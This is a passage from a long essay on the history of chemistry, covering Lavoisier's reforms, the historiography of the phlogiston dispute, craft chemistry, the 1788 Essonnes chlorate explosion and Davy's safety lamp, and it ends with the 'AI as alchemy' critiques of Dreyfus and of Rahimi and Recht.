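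| Old name | Name of 1787 | What the new name told a chemist | Modern formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil of vitriol | Sulphuric acid | Sulphur with the larger share of oxygen | H₂SO₄ |
| Flowers of zinc, or pompholix | Oxide of zinc | Zinc with oxygen | ZnO |
| Glauber's salt | Sulphate of soda | Sulphuric acid with soda | Na₂SO₄ (plus water in the crystals) |

The old names could also mislead. Lavoisier complained in *Preface to Elements of Chemistry*, which opens his 1789 textbook, that there are no butters, oils or flowers in the mineral kingdom, and that most of the substances with these harmless-sounding names were deadly poisons. Carbon dioxide had at least eight names, from van Helmont's "gas sylvestre" to Black's "fixed air". The new system renamed "crystals of Venus" as a salt of copper, so a student no longer had to know the planetary code that Starkey had used in his allegories.

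A chemist who wrote "oxide" instead of "calx" had already conceded the main point in dispute. The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg objected that the French were forcing a choice before anyone had enough evidence to make it. The new names could also spread mistakes. The reformers mistook graphite, which is pure carbon, for a compound and named it "carburet of iron".

But phlogiston chemists had wanted a reform too. Shortly before his death in 1784, Torbern Bergman, a leading Swedish chemist who believed in phlogiston, wrote to Guyton and urged him to get rid of every improper name. He said that those who already knew chemistry would manage and that beginners would learn faster.

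### The list of 1789

To name compounds after their parts, the reformers had to decide which substances had no parts. Lavoisier thought chemists probably knew nothing about the ultimate atoms of matter, and he refused to guess at them. He proposed using "element" for "the last point which analysis is capable of reaching". By this definition, a substance is an element until someone breaks it down. His 1789 textbook listed 33 elements.

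| Group | Number | Members | Modern view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in all the kingdoms of nature | 5 | Light, caloric (heat), oxygen, azote (nitrogen), hydrogen | Three elements; light and heat are not substances |
| Non-metals that form acids | 6 | Sulphur, phosphorus, charcoal; the muriatic, fluoric and boracic "radicals" | Three elements, and three supposed ingredients that nobody had yet isolated |
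| Metals | 17 | Antimony to zinc, in alphabetical order | All elements |
| Earths | 5 | Lime, magnesia, baryta, alumina, silica | All oxides |

Meta-Synthesis' *Periodic Table*, an online database of periodic tables, counts 23 true elements among Lavoisier's 33 simple substances. Lavoisier expected some of the others to be removed from the list. He called the substances simple only "in the present state of our knowledge" (Lavoisier), and he guessed that the earths were metals saturated with oxygen. In 1808 the English chemist Humphry Davy used electricity to obtain calcium, magnesium and barium from three of the earths.

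Lavoisier did not follow his own definition strictly. Nobody had decomposed potash or soda, but he left them off his list because he thought they were obviously compounds. Davy proved him right in 1807. Lavoisier also included the three radicals, which no one had ever seen. Chlorine should have been on the list, since Scheele had isolated it in 1774 and nobody had broken it down. Lavoisier thought it was a compound of oxygen and the muriatic radical, so he listed that radical, which does not exist, instead of chlorine.

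### Heat and acids

The two most serious errors in the new system concerned heat and acids. Lavoisier still thought that the heat of a fire came from the oxygen gas, which held it as "caloric", his new name for the matter of fire. If so, a fire should be hottest when the gas turns into a solid or a liquid. But charcoal burns to a gas and gives out plenty of heat. Berthollet pointed to gunpowder, which burns without air because it gets its oxygen from solid saltpetre, and Lavoisier had no convincing reply.

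In 1798 Count Rumford, an American-born physicist, reported that boring a cannon kept producing heat as long as the borer turned. If heat were a substance stored in the metal, as the caloric theory held, it should have run out. Most physicists still kept the theory until around 1850, giving it up after James Joule had measured how much mechanical work it takes to produce a given amount of heat.

Chemists corrected the theory of acids sooner. Muriatic acid, which Lavoisier had expected to yield oxygen, still yielded none, and prussic acid (HCN) contains none either. In 1810 Davy reported that even white-hot charcoal took no oxygen from dry chlorine, although charcoal removes oxygen from most things. He concluded that chlorine was an element and that muriatic acid contained only chlorine and hydrogen:

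H₂ + Cl₂ → 2 HCl.

Davy applied Lavoisier's definition of an element more strictly than Lavoisier had. Chemists kept using the definition long after they had corrected his list of elements, and they kept the name "oxygen" despite the mistake behind it.

### Geoffroy's table of 1718

Lavoisier's definition, his names and his explanations of reactions all rested on the assumption that compounds consist of ordinary substances that a chemist can take out and put back. Chemists had been working on that assumption for decades. Etienne-François Geoffroy, who later wrote the paper on fraudulent gold-makers, had summed up much of what they knew in his affinity table of 1718.

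The table had sixteen columns. Each had a substance at the top and, below it, the substances that combine with it, from closest affinity to weakest (Museo Galileo, *Affinity tables*). In his paper, translated into English as *Table of the Different Relations Observed in Chemistry between Different Substances* (1996), Geoffroy himself wrote of *rapports*, or relations, and described only what a chemist could see. When several materials are mixed, one of them always unites with a certain other in preference to the rest. If two substances are already combined and a third has more affinity with one of them, the third unites with that one and releases the other.

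In the column for nitric acid, the metals run in the order iron, copper, lead, mercury, silver, according to EBSCO's *Geoffroy Issues the Table of Reactivities*. Silver comes last, so any of the other metals should drive it out of the acid. This is why refiners could recover silver with a copper vessel:

1. They dissolved silver in nitric acid and got a clear solution of silver nitrate.
2. They put in copper. The copper dissolved and turned the liquid blue, while the silver fell to the bottom as a powder: Cu + 2 AgNO₃ → Cu(NO₃)₂ + 2 Ag.
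3. They could then recover the copper by adding iron, which stands higher still: Fe + Cu(NO₃)₂ → Fe(NO₃)₂ + Cu.

By the modern equation, about 29 grams of copper set free 100 grams of silver. A chemist could also tell from the table that silver dropped into a solution of copper would do nothing. William Whewell, in an 1858 edition of his history of the sciences, wrote that the value of such a table had been "immense" at the time.

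Geoffroy admitted that the separation was not always complete, and a modern chemist would put lead above copper in this column of his table. But a chemist could use the table without any theory of atoms or elements. Like most chemists of his time, Geoffroy thought metals were compounds and acids were comparatively simple, yet he entered both in the same way.

### Klein's case against a revolution

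In *A Revolution that never happened* (2015), the historian Ursula Klein takes this table as evidence that Lavoisier reformed chemistry but did not revolutionise it. She counts a change as a scientific revolution if it alters the kinds of things scientists believe in, the kinds of explanation they give and their characteristic methods. She argues that Lavoisier altered none of these.

In the old doctrine of mixts, which Sennert had attacked, the elements were causes rather than ordinary laboratory substances. By Geoffroy's time, chemists who worked with metals, acids and salts thought of a compound as made of substances that stay the same when they are combined and separated again. Klein points out that phlogiston was one of these substances. Geoffroy placed it directly under sulphuric acid in his table because he thought the two combined to make sulphur.

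Lavoisier kept the wall and changed his mind about which things were bricks:

| Substance | Phlogiston chemists | Lavoisier |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Calx of lead + phlogiston | Simple |
| Calx of lead | Simpler than lead | Lead + oxygen |
| Sulphur | Sulphuric acid + phlogiston | Simple |
| Sulphuric acid | Simpler than sulphur | Sulphur + oxygen |

Klein calls the two systems mirror images. Most other classes of substance, such as salts and alloys, kept their places in the classification. Both sides explained reactions as ingredients separating and recombining according to their affinities. Lavoisier ignored transmutation but did not rule it out.

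There is also a good case that Lavoisier's methods were not new. Bergman weighed metals to work out how much phlogiston they contained, and the Berlin chemist Martin Heinrich Klaproth sometimes compared the total weights before and after a reaction. Lavoisier's measurements were usually more precise, but Klein puts this down to his wealth, which bought him instruments that no other chemist had.

Klein's most surprising claim is that Lavoisier made chemistry more theoretical. Phlogiston chemists had two hypothetical substances, phlogiston and the matter of heat. The table the reformers published with their new names in 1787 contained 55 simple substances, and she counts 27 as hypothetical, mostly the unknown radicals of acids. The comparison is a little unfair to Lavoisier, because he dropped most of these radicals within two years. By the same count, only eight or nine of the 33 substances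 on his 1789 list were hypothetical.

Klein's evidence that the groundwork was old seems strong, but whether there was a revolution depends largely on her demanding definition of one. A conceptual breakthrough need only change a field's questions and explanations, and reclassifying simple substances as compounds and compounds as simple substances did change them. A chemist who accepted the new classification stopped trying to find out what lead was made of and began to look for the metals in lime and magnesia. He also had to explain where the hydrogen came from when a metal dissolved in acid. That question led Lavoisier to the composition of water, and he could not have learned from Geoffroy's table that water is a compound.

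### Kuhn's paradigm shift

The best-known account of the episode is almost the opposite of Klein's. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used the overthrow of phlogiston as a leading example of a "paradigm shift". A paradigm is, roughly, the set of theories, problems and standards that a scientific community takes for granted. As Chemistry World's *How an event in chemistry shaped philosophy* summarises it, scientists work for a long time within one paradigm, results accumulate that it cannot easily explain, the field falls into crisis, and a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn thought that the two paradigms are "incommensurable", meaning that scientists have no neutral standard for comparing them. He wrote that "after discovering oxygen Lavoisier worked in a different world".

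Chemists seem to have moved between these worlds quite easily. They could translate most statements about phlogiston into statements about oxygen, and both sides used the same balances, salts and acids. The timing of the crisis also fits Kuhn's account poorly, since Lavoisier took up combustion only months after chemists had settled that metals gain weight. The new gases caused more trouble, and by the 1780s almost every phlogiston chemist who studied them had his own theory of what they were.

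Kuhn's argument that the two sides had different standards is stronger. Phlogiston chemists thought it important to explain why metals resemble one another, and Lavoisier largely dropped the question. Someone who cared about it had a reason to prefer the older theory, and no experiment could show that the question was unimportant. Kuhn therefore held that historians can call Joseph Priestley unreasonable for resisting as long as he did, but can find no point at which his resistance became illogical. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang (2010) replies that this explains why such disputes last but not why they end.

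### Counting the converts

Chang examined several philosophers' explanations of why nearly all chemists changed sides so quickly, and found none of them convincing. He suspected that they had been trying to explain something that never happened. He therefore drew up a list of 24 people who did not go along with Lavoisier's system:

- Eleven "die-hards" kept phlogiston. They include Priestley, the engineer James Watt and the geologist James Hutton.
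- Eight "fence-sitters" would not choose, or accepted only parts of the new system. Cavendish is the most important.
- Five were newer opponents who disliked Lavoisier's chemistry for other reasons. Davy and Rumford are among them.

He also found a letter from March 1800 in which Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, told the astronomer William Herschel that the French system "already totters on its base". Banks advised him to write "radiant heat" instead of "caloric".

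Cavendish's position shows why a careful chemist could hold out. In 1784 he proposed that hydrogen is water with phlogiston added and that oxygen is water with phlogiston removed. Write W for water, φ for phlogiston and B for whatever is left of a metal without its phlogiston. The main reactions then balance:

- Burning hydrogen: (W + φ) + (W − φ) = 2W.
- Calcining a metal: (B + φ) + (W − φ) = B + W.
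- Passing steam over hot iron: (B + φ) + 2W = (B + W) + (W + φ).

In the second line, the calx is heavier than the metal because it has taken up water. In the third, the iron becomes a calx and hydrogen comes off, as in Lavoisier's gun barrel. Cavendish said it would be very hard to decide between the two theories by experiment, and that he preferred the familiar one. Both theories depended on an ingredient that nobody could collect, phlogiston in Cavendish's and caloric in Lavoisier's.

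The philosopher Martin Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, thinks that Chang's list proves very little because it doesn't include the number of chemists on the other side. For France, he uses figures from the historian Carleton Perrin. Forty-five authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, another 24 declared their support during the 1790s, and six, or 8 per cent of the 75, went on resisting after 1789.

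Kusch also disputes individual names. Macquer and Bergman died in 1784 and Scheele in 1786, so they can hardly have resisted a textbook published in 1789. Berthollet rejected Lavoisier's theory of acids but was one of his closest allies. The dates at which other chemists changed their minds vary a good deal:

| Chemist | Position |
|---|---|
| Martinus van Marum, Netherlands | Decides in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suits his research on electricity better |
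| Richard Kirwan, Ireland | Publishes the fullest defence of phlogiston in 1787 and gives it up in 1791 |
| Johan Gadolin, Finland | Listed by Chang as a fence-sitter; publishes the first textbook of the new chemistry in Swedish in 1798 |
| Martin Heinrich Klaproth, Berlin | Tells the Prussian Academy in 1792 that he cannot decide; accepts the new system by 1807 at the latest |
| Joseph Priestley, England and later America | Accepts the oxygen theory of acids in 1788 and the oxidation of metals in 1796, but defends phlogiston to the end |

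Such counts are uncertain. Klein, for example, describes Klaproth as hesitating in 1792, while Kusch counts him among Lavoisier's leading supporters in Berlin at about the same time. Priestley accepted much of Lavoisier's chemistry, including its mistaken theory of acids, but still believed in phlogiston.

Kusch is more convincing than Chang on the numbers, at least for France. Chang is right that the change was slower than the textbooks suggest. Only 60 per cent of Perrin's authors had declared themselves by 1789, though some of the later ones may have been newcomers who had never believed in phlogiston. The main debates in Germany and Sweden came five to ten years after the French one. The newer opponents of Lavoisier whom Chang cites are a separate case, because most of them did not want to bring phlogiston back. They were attacking caloric and the theory of acids, where Lavoisier was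 mistaken. Davy toyed with reviving phlogiston during the wars with Napoleon, but dropped the idea soon after they ended.

### Reasons to change sides

Some chemists changed sides because of a particular experiment, or the lack of one. Kirwan believed that oxygen and phlogiston could combine to form fixed air. Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated his book into French, and her husband and his allies answered it chapter by chapter. Kirwan conceded in 1791 because, he said, he knew "of no clear and decisive experiment" in which fixed air had formed this way.

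Most chemists could not check the crucial results for themselves. Klaproth told the Prussian Academy that he would need precision instruments to repeat the synthesis of water, and as far as anyone knows he never repeated it. Lavoisier's published figures were also not fully reliable. He stated that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen, but the true figure is about 0.888.

Kusch argues that chemists in this position still had good reasons to change, because they could judge whom to trust. They knew who had been right before, whose results others had repeated, and who could answer objections. His best example, taken from the historian Karl Hufbauer, is a German dispute over the red calx of mercury.

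In 1790 and 1791 several German phlogiston chemists claimed that the freshly made calx gives off no oxygen when heated. They said Lavoisier must have used an old sample that had absorbed water from the air. Chemists in Berlin repeated the experiment many times and always found oxygen. By 1792 their opponents admitted that the gas appeared but insisted that it came from the water, and that a properly dried calx would give none. No experiment could meet this demand, because whenever oxygen appeared, the opponents could say that the calx had not been dry enough. The two sides could not agree on the result until they agreed on who had done the experiment properly, and they could not agree on that without knowing the right result. Sociologists of science call this circle the "experimenters' regress".

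The Berlin chemist Sigismund Hermbstädt broke the deadlock in 1793. He heated the calx in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including physicians, civil servants and his opponents' students. His opponents supplied some of the calx, and he offered them some of his in return. Each time, the gas it gave off weighed as much as the calx had lost. He published the results in a widely read newspaper, and within months most of the resistance had collapsed.

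Hermbstädt won partly through good publicity, but he also dealt with the objections. He used a sample his opponents had supplied, so they could not easily blame it. Kusch concedes that he has only sketched an explanation and that the German case cannot represent the whole of Europe.

Klein adds the practical reason that teachers needed one system beginners could follow, whereas the phlogiston chemists offered a dozen. Those chemists also couldn't produce a rival set of names because they disagreed about what each compound contained. Klaproth had accepted the new system by his 1807 lectures, and Klein thinks teaching was the reason.

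Chang gives some weight to Lavoisier's campaign, which included the new names and a new journal, the *Annales de chimie*, but he does not think it was enough to explain phlogiston's defeat. The revolutionary government executed Lavoisier in 1794 for his work as a tax collector, and his group slowly broke up, yet phlogiston did not return. Chang concludes that chemists had already been moving for decades towards explaining everything by composition, and that phlogiston fitted this approach badly. Klein disagrees that it fitted badly, since Geoffroy had included phlogiston in his table in 1718.

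### What disappeared with phlogiston

Chang believes that chemists gave up phlogiston too early. In his book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), he argued that they lost at least two useful ideas by doing so.

Phlogiston theory explained why metals are alike, for instance in being shiny and easy to hammer into shape, by saying that they all contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's seventeen metals had no ingredient in common, so he had nothing to replace this explanation. Physicists explained the similarity only in the twentieth century, when they traced these properties to electrons that move freely through the metal.

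The other was an idea of stored energy. The English chemist William Odling pointed out in 1871 that phlogiston chemists had recognised a power that all fuels share and can pass on to other bodies. Lavoisier held that the heat of a fire came from the oxygen gas, and so overlooked this power. Chang suggests that chemists who kept phlogiston might have discovered the conservation of energy sooner, and perhaps the electron too.

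Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher who learned of the episode from Chang's book, grants that Lavoisier had the better kind of theory, because chemists could investigate and correct a claim about composition. But he thinks Lavoisier's group should have looked for what phlogiston explained better and built that into the new system, and he offers this as a lesson for innovators. He argues that by discarding phlogiston entirely, the group held back the understanding of energy and electrons in chemistry by decades.

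The resemblance between phlogiston and electrons is real. When zinc turns to oxide, each atom gives up two electrons, and oxygen takes them:

2 Zn → 2 Zn²⁺ + 4 e⁻

O₂ + 4 e⁻ → 2 O²⁻.

A metal does lose something when it calcines, but the two electrons make up less than 0.002 per cent of the atom's weight, too little for any eighteenth-century balance to detect. The parallel is looser for charcoal, since carbon and oxygen atoms share electrons when they combine.

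The delay is much harder to establish. Kusch objects that although more than two dozen eighteenth-century authors connected phlogiston with electricity, they didn't agree on what either one was. Cavendish at first identified phlogiston with hydrogen, as Kirwan did, and hydrogen is nothing like an electron. Van Marum, the leading expert on the connection, chose Lavoisier's system. Physicists discovered the electron in 1897 by studying electric currents in evacuated glass tubes. This work depended on good vacuum pumps, which a belief in phlogiston would not have improved. Shimi's advice doesn't depend on the delay. Lavoisier's followers could have kept asking why metals are alike without believing in phlogiston.

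## What chemical practice could do before and after the theory

While chemists argued over phlogiston, assayers, potters and acid makers kept producing reliable goods, and few of them needed to take a side. Their work tests whether a craft needs the right theory to become dependable.

### Gold, porcelain, acid and bleach

Assaying gold is the oldest case. An assayer measures how much gold a coin or an ingot contains, and his mistakes cost somebody money. The central operation is cupellation, which metalworkers were using to separate silver from lead by about 3000 BC. Lazarus Ercker, a Saxon assayer, described the whole procedure for gold in a 1574 manual. The steps are given below with modern weights.

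1. The assayer takes 100 milligrams of an alloy that is, say, 75 per cent gold, 15 per cent silver and 10 per cent copper. He adds 210 milligrams of silver, so that there is three times as much silver as gold.
2. He melts everything with lead in a cupel, a small cup of bone ash, in a current of air. The lead turns into a liquid oxide, 2 Pb + O₂ → 2 PbO, which soaks into the cup and takes the copper with it. A bead of gold and silver remains, weighing 300 milligrams.
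3. He flattens the bead and boils it in nitric acid, which dissolves the silver. The 75 milligrams left over are gold. Without the extra silver, the gold would have shielded some of the original silver from the acid.

The lead in the cupel calcines. Chemists misunderstood calcination until the 1770s, but assayers only had to know that it happened every time. Laboratories still use cupellation as a reference method for gold.

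European porcelain came out of a failed attempt to make gold. Johann Friedrich Böttger, an apothecary's apprentice, boasted in Berlin that he could make gold and fled to Saxony in 1701, where the elector Augustus the Strong locked him up and set him to work. He produced none. Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who had made the great burning lens that Homberg used, drew him into the search for a porcelain like China's. A laboratory note of 15 January 1708 lists seven mixtures, one of clay alone and six of clay with alabaster, in ratios from 4:1 to 9:1. The mixtures with the least alabaster came out of the kiln white and translucent. Augustus founded a factory in 1710 and installed it in the castle at Meissen.

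In 1746 John Roebuck, a physician in Birmingham, began making sulphuric acid in chambers lined with lead, which the acid hardly attacks. Earlier makers had used glass globes, which they could not make very large. Roebuck burned sulphur with a little saltpetre above a layer of water. On the theory of the day, burning released an acid that the sulphur already contained. In fact he was adding oxygen and water to the sulphur, and the saltpetre supplied a gas that carried the oxygen across:

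SO₂ + NO₂ + H₂O → H₂SO₄ + NO

2 NO + O₂ → 2 NO₂.

Berthollet's bleach is a different sort of case, because he did have a theory and it was partly wrong. He became inspector of a dyeworks in 1784, according to Slovaronline's *Berthollet, Comte Claude-Louis*, and developed chlorine as a bleach while accepting Lavoisier's view that it contained oxygen. Linen makers had until then spread their cloth on grass for months. Berthollet had seen bubbles of oxygen rise from chlorine water in sunlight, and he supposed that chlorine gave up its oxygen to the colouring matter in the same way. The oxygen came from the water:

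2 Cl₂ + 2 H₂O → 4 HCl + O₂.

Berthollet was right that bleaching is a kind of oxidation, and this was the part of the theory that mattered to a bleacher. James Watt, who never gave up phlogiston, learned the bleaching process from Berthollet in Paris and had his father-in-law try it near Glasgow.

| Product | Working method | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gold assay | By 1574 | 1770s: Lavoisier finds that calcining metals take up part of the air |
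| Porcelain | 1708 | 1924: mineralogists identify mullite, the mineral that forms in the fired clay |
| Lead-chamber acid | 1746 | 1806: Clément and Desormes work out what the saltpetre does |
| Chlorine bleach | 1785 | 1810: Davy concludes that chlorine is an element |

These successes don't show how often craftsmen failed, and nobody has counted the failures. All four makers also had the advantage of soon seeing whether a batch was good. Quick checks like these are much less help in detecting slow harm. Lead fumes poisoned assayers and potters over years, and no trial at the furnace would have revealed it.

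The theory owed much to the crafts. Klein points out that chemists built their idea of a compound chiefly on metals, acids, alkalis and salts, nearly all of which came from workshops or laboratories rather than straight from nature. Lavoisier left many useful materials out of his system. He studied porcelain and coal, but his theory explained little about either.

### What the theory added

Chemists who knew what a compound contained could work out how much of each ingredient to use. Saltpetre, three-quarters of ordinary gunpowder, is the clearest example. French collectors scraped it from the walls and floors of stables and cellars and washed it with wood ash, because experience had taught them that this improved it. Much of what they scraped up was calcium nitrate, and the potash in the ash converted it:

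Ca(NO₃)₂ + K₂CO₃ → 2 KNO₃ + CaCO₃.

By this equation, 100 pounds of calcium nitrate need 84 pounds of potash and yield 123 pounds of saltpetre. A collector who used too little ash lost some of this saltpetre. Lavoisier was one of the four directors of the state Gunpowder Administration from 1775, and its inspectors taught collectors to use potash itself. Bret (1994), in *Lavoisier à la régie des poudres*, credits potash with helping to double national output in twelve years. He judges the overall scientific record mixed, since the artificial saltpetre beds, in which the directors had placed their hopes, did only moderately well.

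None of this depended on the oxygen theory. Chemists got a good deal of practical use out of knowing what substances are made of before anyone knew why things burn. Lavoisier's first chemical study, which he began in 1764, didn't need the theory either. He showed that gypsum gives off pure water when it turns into plaster of Paris, and that plaster sets because it takes water up again (*Lavoisier Antoine-Laurent*).

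The oxygen theory proved useful in making sulphuric acid in lead chambers. Clément and Desormes saw that the saltpetre held far too little oxygen to account for the acid, so the rest had to come from the air. The gas from the saltpetre was therefore not used up, and in 1827 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac proposed a tower to catch it for reuse. A maker who believed the older theory, that burning sulphur breaks it down, would have had no reason to build such a tower.

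Chemists could also recognise one substance under several names. In 1736 Henri-Louis Duhamel du Monceau showed that common salt and soda share a base, so it was sensible to offer a French prize for making soda from salt. Chemists could also rule out impossible projects. Pure lead ore, PbS, is 87 per cent lead by weight, so an inventor who promises 95 pounds of lead from 100 pounds of ore is mistaken or lying, whatever furnace he uses. Ruling out such projects saved money, but only where the analysis was right. Because of Lavoisier's theory of acids, for example, chemists spent a generation looking for oxygen in muriatic acid, which contains none.

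### The powder trial at Essonnes

In 1788 the leading oxygen chemists tried to design a better gunpowder. Berthollet had passed chlorine into a strong solution of potash and obtained crystals of a new salt, now called potassium chlorate:

3 Cl₂ + 6 KOH → KClO₃ + 5 KCl + 3 H₂O.

The salt exploded with charcoal and, when heated, gave off more oxygen than saltpetre. In modern figures, chlorate loses 39 per cent of its weight as oxygen, while moderately heated saltpetre loses 16 per cent. Gunpowder gets its oxygen from saltpetre, so a salt that gave off more looked like an obvious improvement.

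Lavoisier had good reason for confidence. Before 1775 inspectors had accepted war powder that threw a test shot 136 to 155 metres, and by 1778 the Administration's powder threw it 224 to 253 metres. He ordered a large batch of chlorate from the Paris Arsenal. Roth reports in *Chlorates* that the chemists found the most explosive mixture by trial and error on small samples. It was about three-quarters chlorate, with sulphur and charcoal.

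They arranged the first large trial at the powder works at Essonnes, south of Paris, for six in the morning on 27 October 1788. Lavoisier and Berthollet travelled down the day before, with Marie-Anne Lavoisier. Workmen had set up a mortar in the open, with a pestle they could drive by a crank from behind a wall of thick planks.

The mortar held sixteen pounds of the mixture, which the workers had dampened for safety. The wet mass stuck to the pestle. Le Tors, who was in charge of the trial, grew impatient, added four pounds of dry mixture and kept pushing the powder back down with his stick. When the others warned him, he answered that there was no danger yet because the ingredients were not fully mixed. Lavoisier was angry. He said a protective wall was pointless if people stood around the mortar, and he insisted that everyone stay behind the wall while the pestle was moving.

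When the powder looked even, the party went to breakfast and left two workmen on guard behind the planks. They walked back at about half past eight. Le Tors went ahead with a young woman, Mademoiselle Chevraud, whose brother worked for the Administration, while the others stopped to show Berthollet a workshop. As the two in front reached the mortar, it exploded and threw them some nine metres against a wall. She died at once and he died half an hour later. The workmen behind the planks were unhurt. (Roth calls Le Tors the director of the factory. Bret, who has worked on the Administration's papers, makes him one of its four directors, which is probably right.)

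Le Tors was reckless, but poor discipline may not fully explain the deaths. His judgement that half-mixed powder was safe may well have come from years of working with ordinary gunpowder, which is made with saltpetre instead of chlorate. Chlorate gives out heat when it breaks down, whereas saltpetre absorbs it, and chlorate mixed with sulphur can go off from friction or even while standing. Britain banned mixtures of chlorate and sulphur in fireworks in 1894. Nobody in 1788 could have derived these dangers from the oxygen theory, because chemists could use it to work out how much oxygen a salt held but not how easily the salt would release it. Lavoisier's account of heat was at its weakest on gunpowder, as Berthollet himself had pointed out. Bret likewise concludes that neither chemistry nor physics could yet explain everything that happens in gunpowder.

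The theory had drawn them towards the danger, since chlorate attracted them because of its oxygen. A plank wall saved the two workmen, and its protection did not depend on whether anyone believed in oxygen or phlogiston. Roth writes that the accident ended French attempts to use chlorate in gunpowder. Lavoisier wanted to continue, and he told the minister that he was ready to resume the work, which he thought necessary.

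Accidents of this sort happened on both sides of the chemical revolution. Johann Gottlob Lehmann, a chemist in St Petersburg, died in 1767 from the fumes released when a crucible of arsenic burst, according to Today in Science History. An explosion of potassium, which Davy had recently discovered, temporarily blinded Gay-Lussac (Kemsley 2015, *Chemical safety through history*). Gunpowder was still dangerous too, despite its long use. On 31 August 1794 the gunpowder works at Grenelle in Paris blew up, with about a thousand victims (Parcours Révolution's *The Explosion of the Grenelle Gunpowder Factory*). The government had opened the works unfinished in its hurry to supply a war, while Fourcroy, Guyton and Berthollet were helping to direct the war effort.

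### The miners' lamp

Coal mines give off firedamp, a gas that explodes when it is mixed with the right proportion of air and lit by a candle. On 25 May 1812 a firedamp explosion killed 92 men and boys at Felling colliery near Gateshead. In the worst places miners worked by the light of sparks from a steel wheel turning against flint, which was dim and not entirely safe.

A local society appealed to Humphry Davy, who visited the coalfield in August 1815 and had samples of the gas sent to London. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) dates the start of Davy's intensive work, with Michael Faraday assisting, to the week of 9 October. Davy believed he had a safe lamp by the end of the month. His paper *On the Fire-Damp of Coal Mines* describes the experiments.

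- He analysed several specimens and found the same inflammable gas in all of them. It was marsh gas, now called methane, so a lamp that was safe with one mine's gas ought to be safe with another's.
- He mixed the gas with air in different proportions. With three parts of air or fewer it burned without exploding, and with fifteen it merely enlarged the candle flame. The explosion was strongest at seven or eight parts. The modern equation, CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O, would put the ideal at about nine and a half.
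- He tested how hot a thing must be to set the mixture off. Red-hot iron ignited hydrogen easily but did not ignite firedamp.
- He tried to send explosions down narrow tubes. An explosive mixture of air and coal gas, which catches fire more readily than firedamp, would not explode in a glass tube a seventh of an inch wide. Metal tubes stopped flames better than glass ones of the same width.

Davy thought that the narrow tube "probably" cooled the burning gas too much for it to ignite the gas beyond. His early lamps drew their air through such tubes. By the end of December he had found that wire gauze did the same job and let the light out. John Buddle, who managed Wallsend colliery, hung a gauze lamp in a mine, watched it glow red, and told the men around him, "we have at last subdued this monster" (quoted in Thomas, 2015, *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*).

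Sources disagree about how much theory went into Davy's lamp. The Science Museum Group credits his understanding of the underlying principles and notes that some call the lamp one of the first cases of technology as applied science. James finds it unclear what was scientific about the lamp, and observes that calling it scientific was useful against Davy's rival George Stephenson, a colliery engineer with no scientific training who thought firedamp was hydrogen. Stephenson reasoned that burnt air would keep an explosion from spreading, and he successfully tested his own lamp in a dangerous part of his mine on 21 October 1815. Davy objected that the holes in Stephenson's lamp were far too large to be safe.

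Davy used some theory. He knew how to identify a gas and that metal conducts heat better than glass, but he had no theory of flame from which to calculate a safe mesh. In January 1816 he was still looking for the limits by trial, as he explains in *Farther Experiments on the Combustion of Explosive Mixtures Confined by Wire-Gauze*. A longer study, *Some Researches on Flame*, followed a year later, when the lamp was already in general use. While experimenting with a lamp, Davy had also noticed that a hot platinum wire keeps glowing in a mixture of gas and air after the flame has gone out, which he reported in a companion paper of 1817. Thomas regards the companion paper as the foundation of the science of combustion, so here the safety lamp helped to produce the theory.

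Davy also worked on a smaller scale than the powder makers at Essonnes. He learned how firedamp explodes by testing six or seven cubic inches at a time in a narrow-necked bottle. The powder makers started with small samples too, but then increased the amount to twenty pounds.

The lamp's effect on deaths depends on whether one counts deaths per ton of coal or total deaths. James reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east fell steeply after 1815. But in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), Buddle told the House of Lords that about as many miners were dying as before. He did not blame the lamp, because owners were using it to work mines, and to reopen old ones, that nobody could otherwise have entered. Both accounts can be true, since the number of deaths stays the same if the death rate halves while output doubles.

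Davy also found that a draught of six or seven feet a second could push the lamp's flame against the gauze and ignite the gas outside, so he warned users and added shields. Many owners kept using unshielded lamps as mine ventilation grew stronger. In 1880 the chairman of a royal commission wrote that an unshielded Davy lamp in such a current was "attended with risk of accident, almost amounting to certainty", and a member of Parliament was still quoting him in 1886 (Hansard).

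People made many reliable chemical products without a correct theory, and a better theory did not prevent accidents with substances nobody had handled before. Both the craftsmen and the chemists relied on being able to fail and try again. When a kiln firing failed, Böttger lost a batch of clay. The explosion at Essonnes killed two people, but Lavoisier and Berthollet survived to report what had happened, and the rest of France went on making gunpowder with saltpetre. Pessimists about superintelligence do not expect people to be able to fail and try again with it.

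## How the comparison with alchemy is used in the AI debate

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the first well-known critic to call AI an alchemy. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He thought AI was getting nowhere, and was not worried about superintelligence. He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found quick success on simple cases followed by little progress on hard ones. Researchers took the early successes for first steps towards a thinking machine, and Dreyfus compared them to alchemists who kept expecting gold because they had got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt.

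The "dirt" was cinnabar, an ore of mercury:

HgS + O₂ → Hg + SO₂.

The mercury is already in the ore, so extracting it is no evidence that a furnace can make gold. Dreyfus thought AI researchers likewise had no reason to believe that their successes led towards their goal.

He was largely right about the programs of his day, which followed hand-written rules. But computers now do all four tasks well, mostly because engineers replaced those rules with deep learning. The long failure of one method turned out to be poor evidence that the goal was unreachable. Even the old method eventually succeeded at chess, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by examining enormous numbers of positions.

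### Rahimi and Recht's complaint

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht made a different complaint, about methods that worked. They had won a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an old paper, which *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) identifies as *Random Features for Large-scale Kernel Machines*. Rahimi used the acceptance speech to say that machine learning had become alchemy, with researchers collecting tricks that worked well but that nobody understood.

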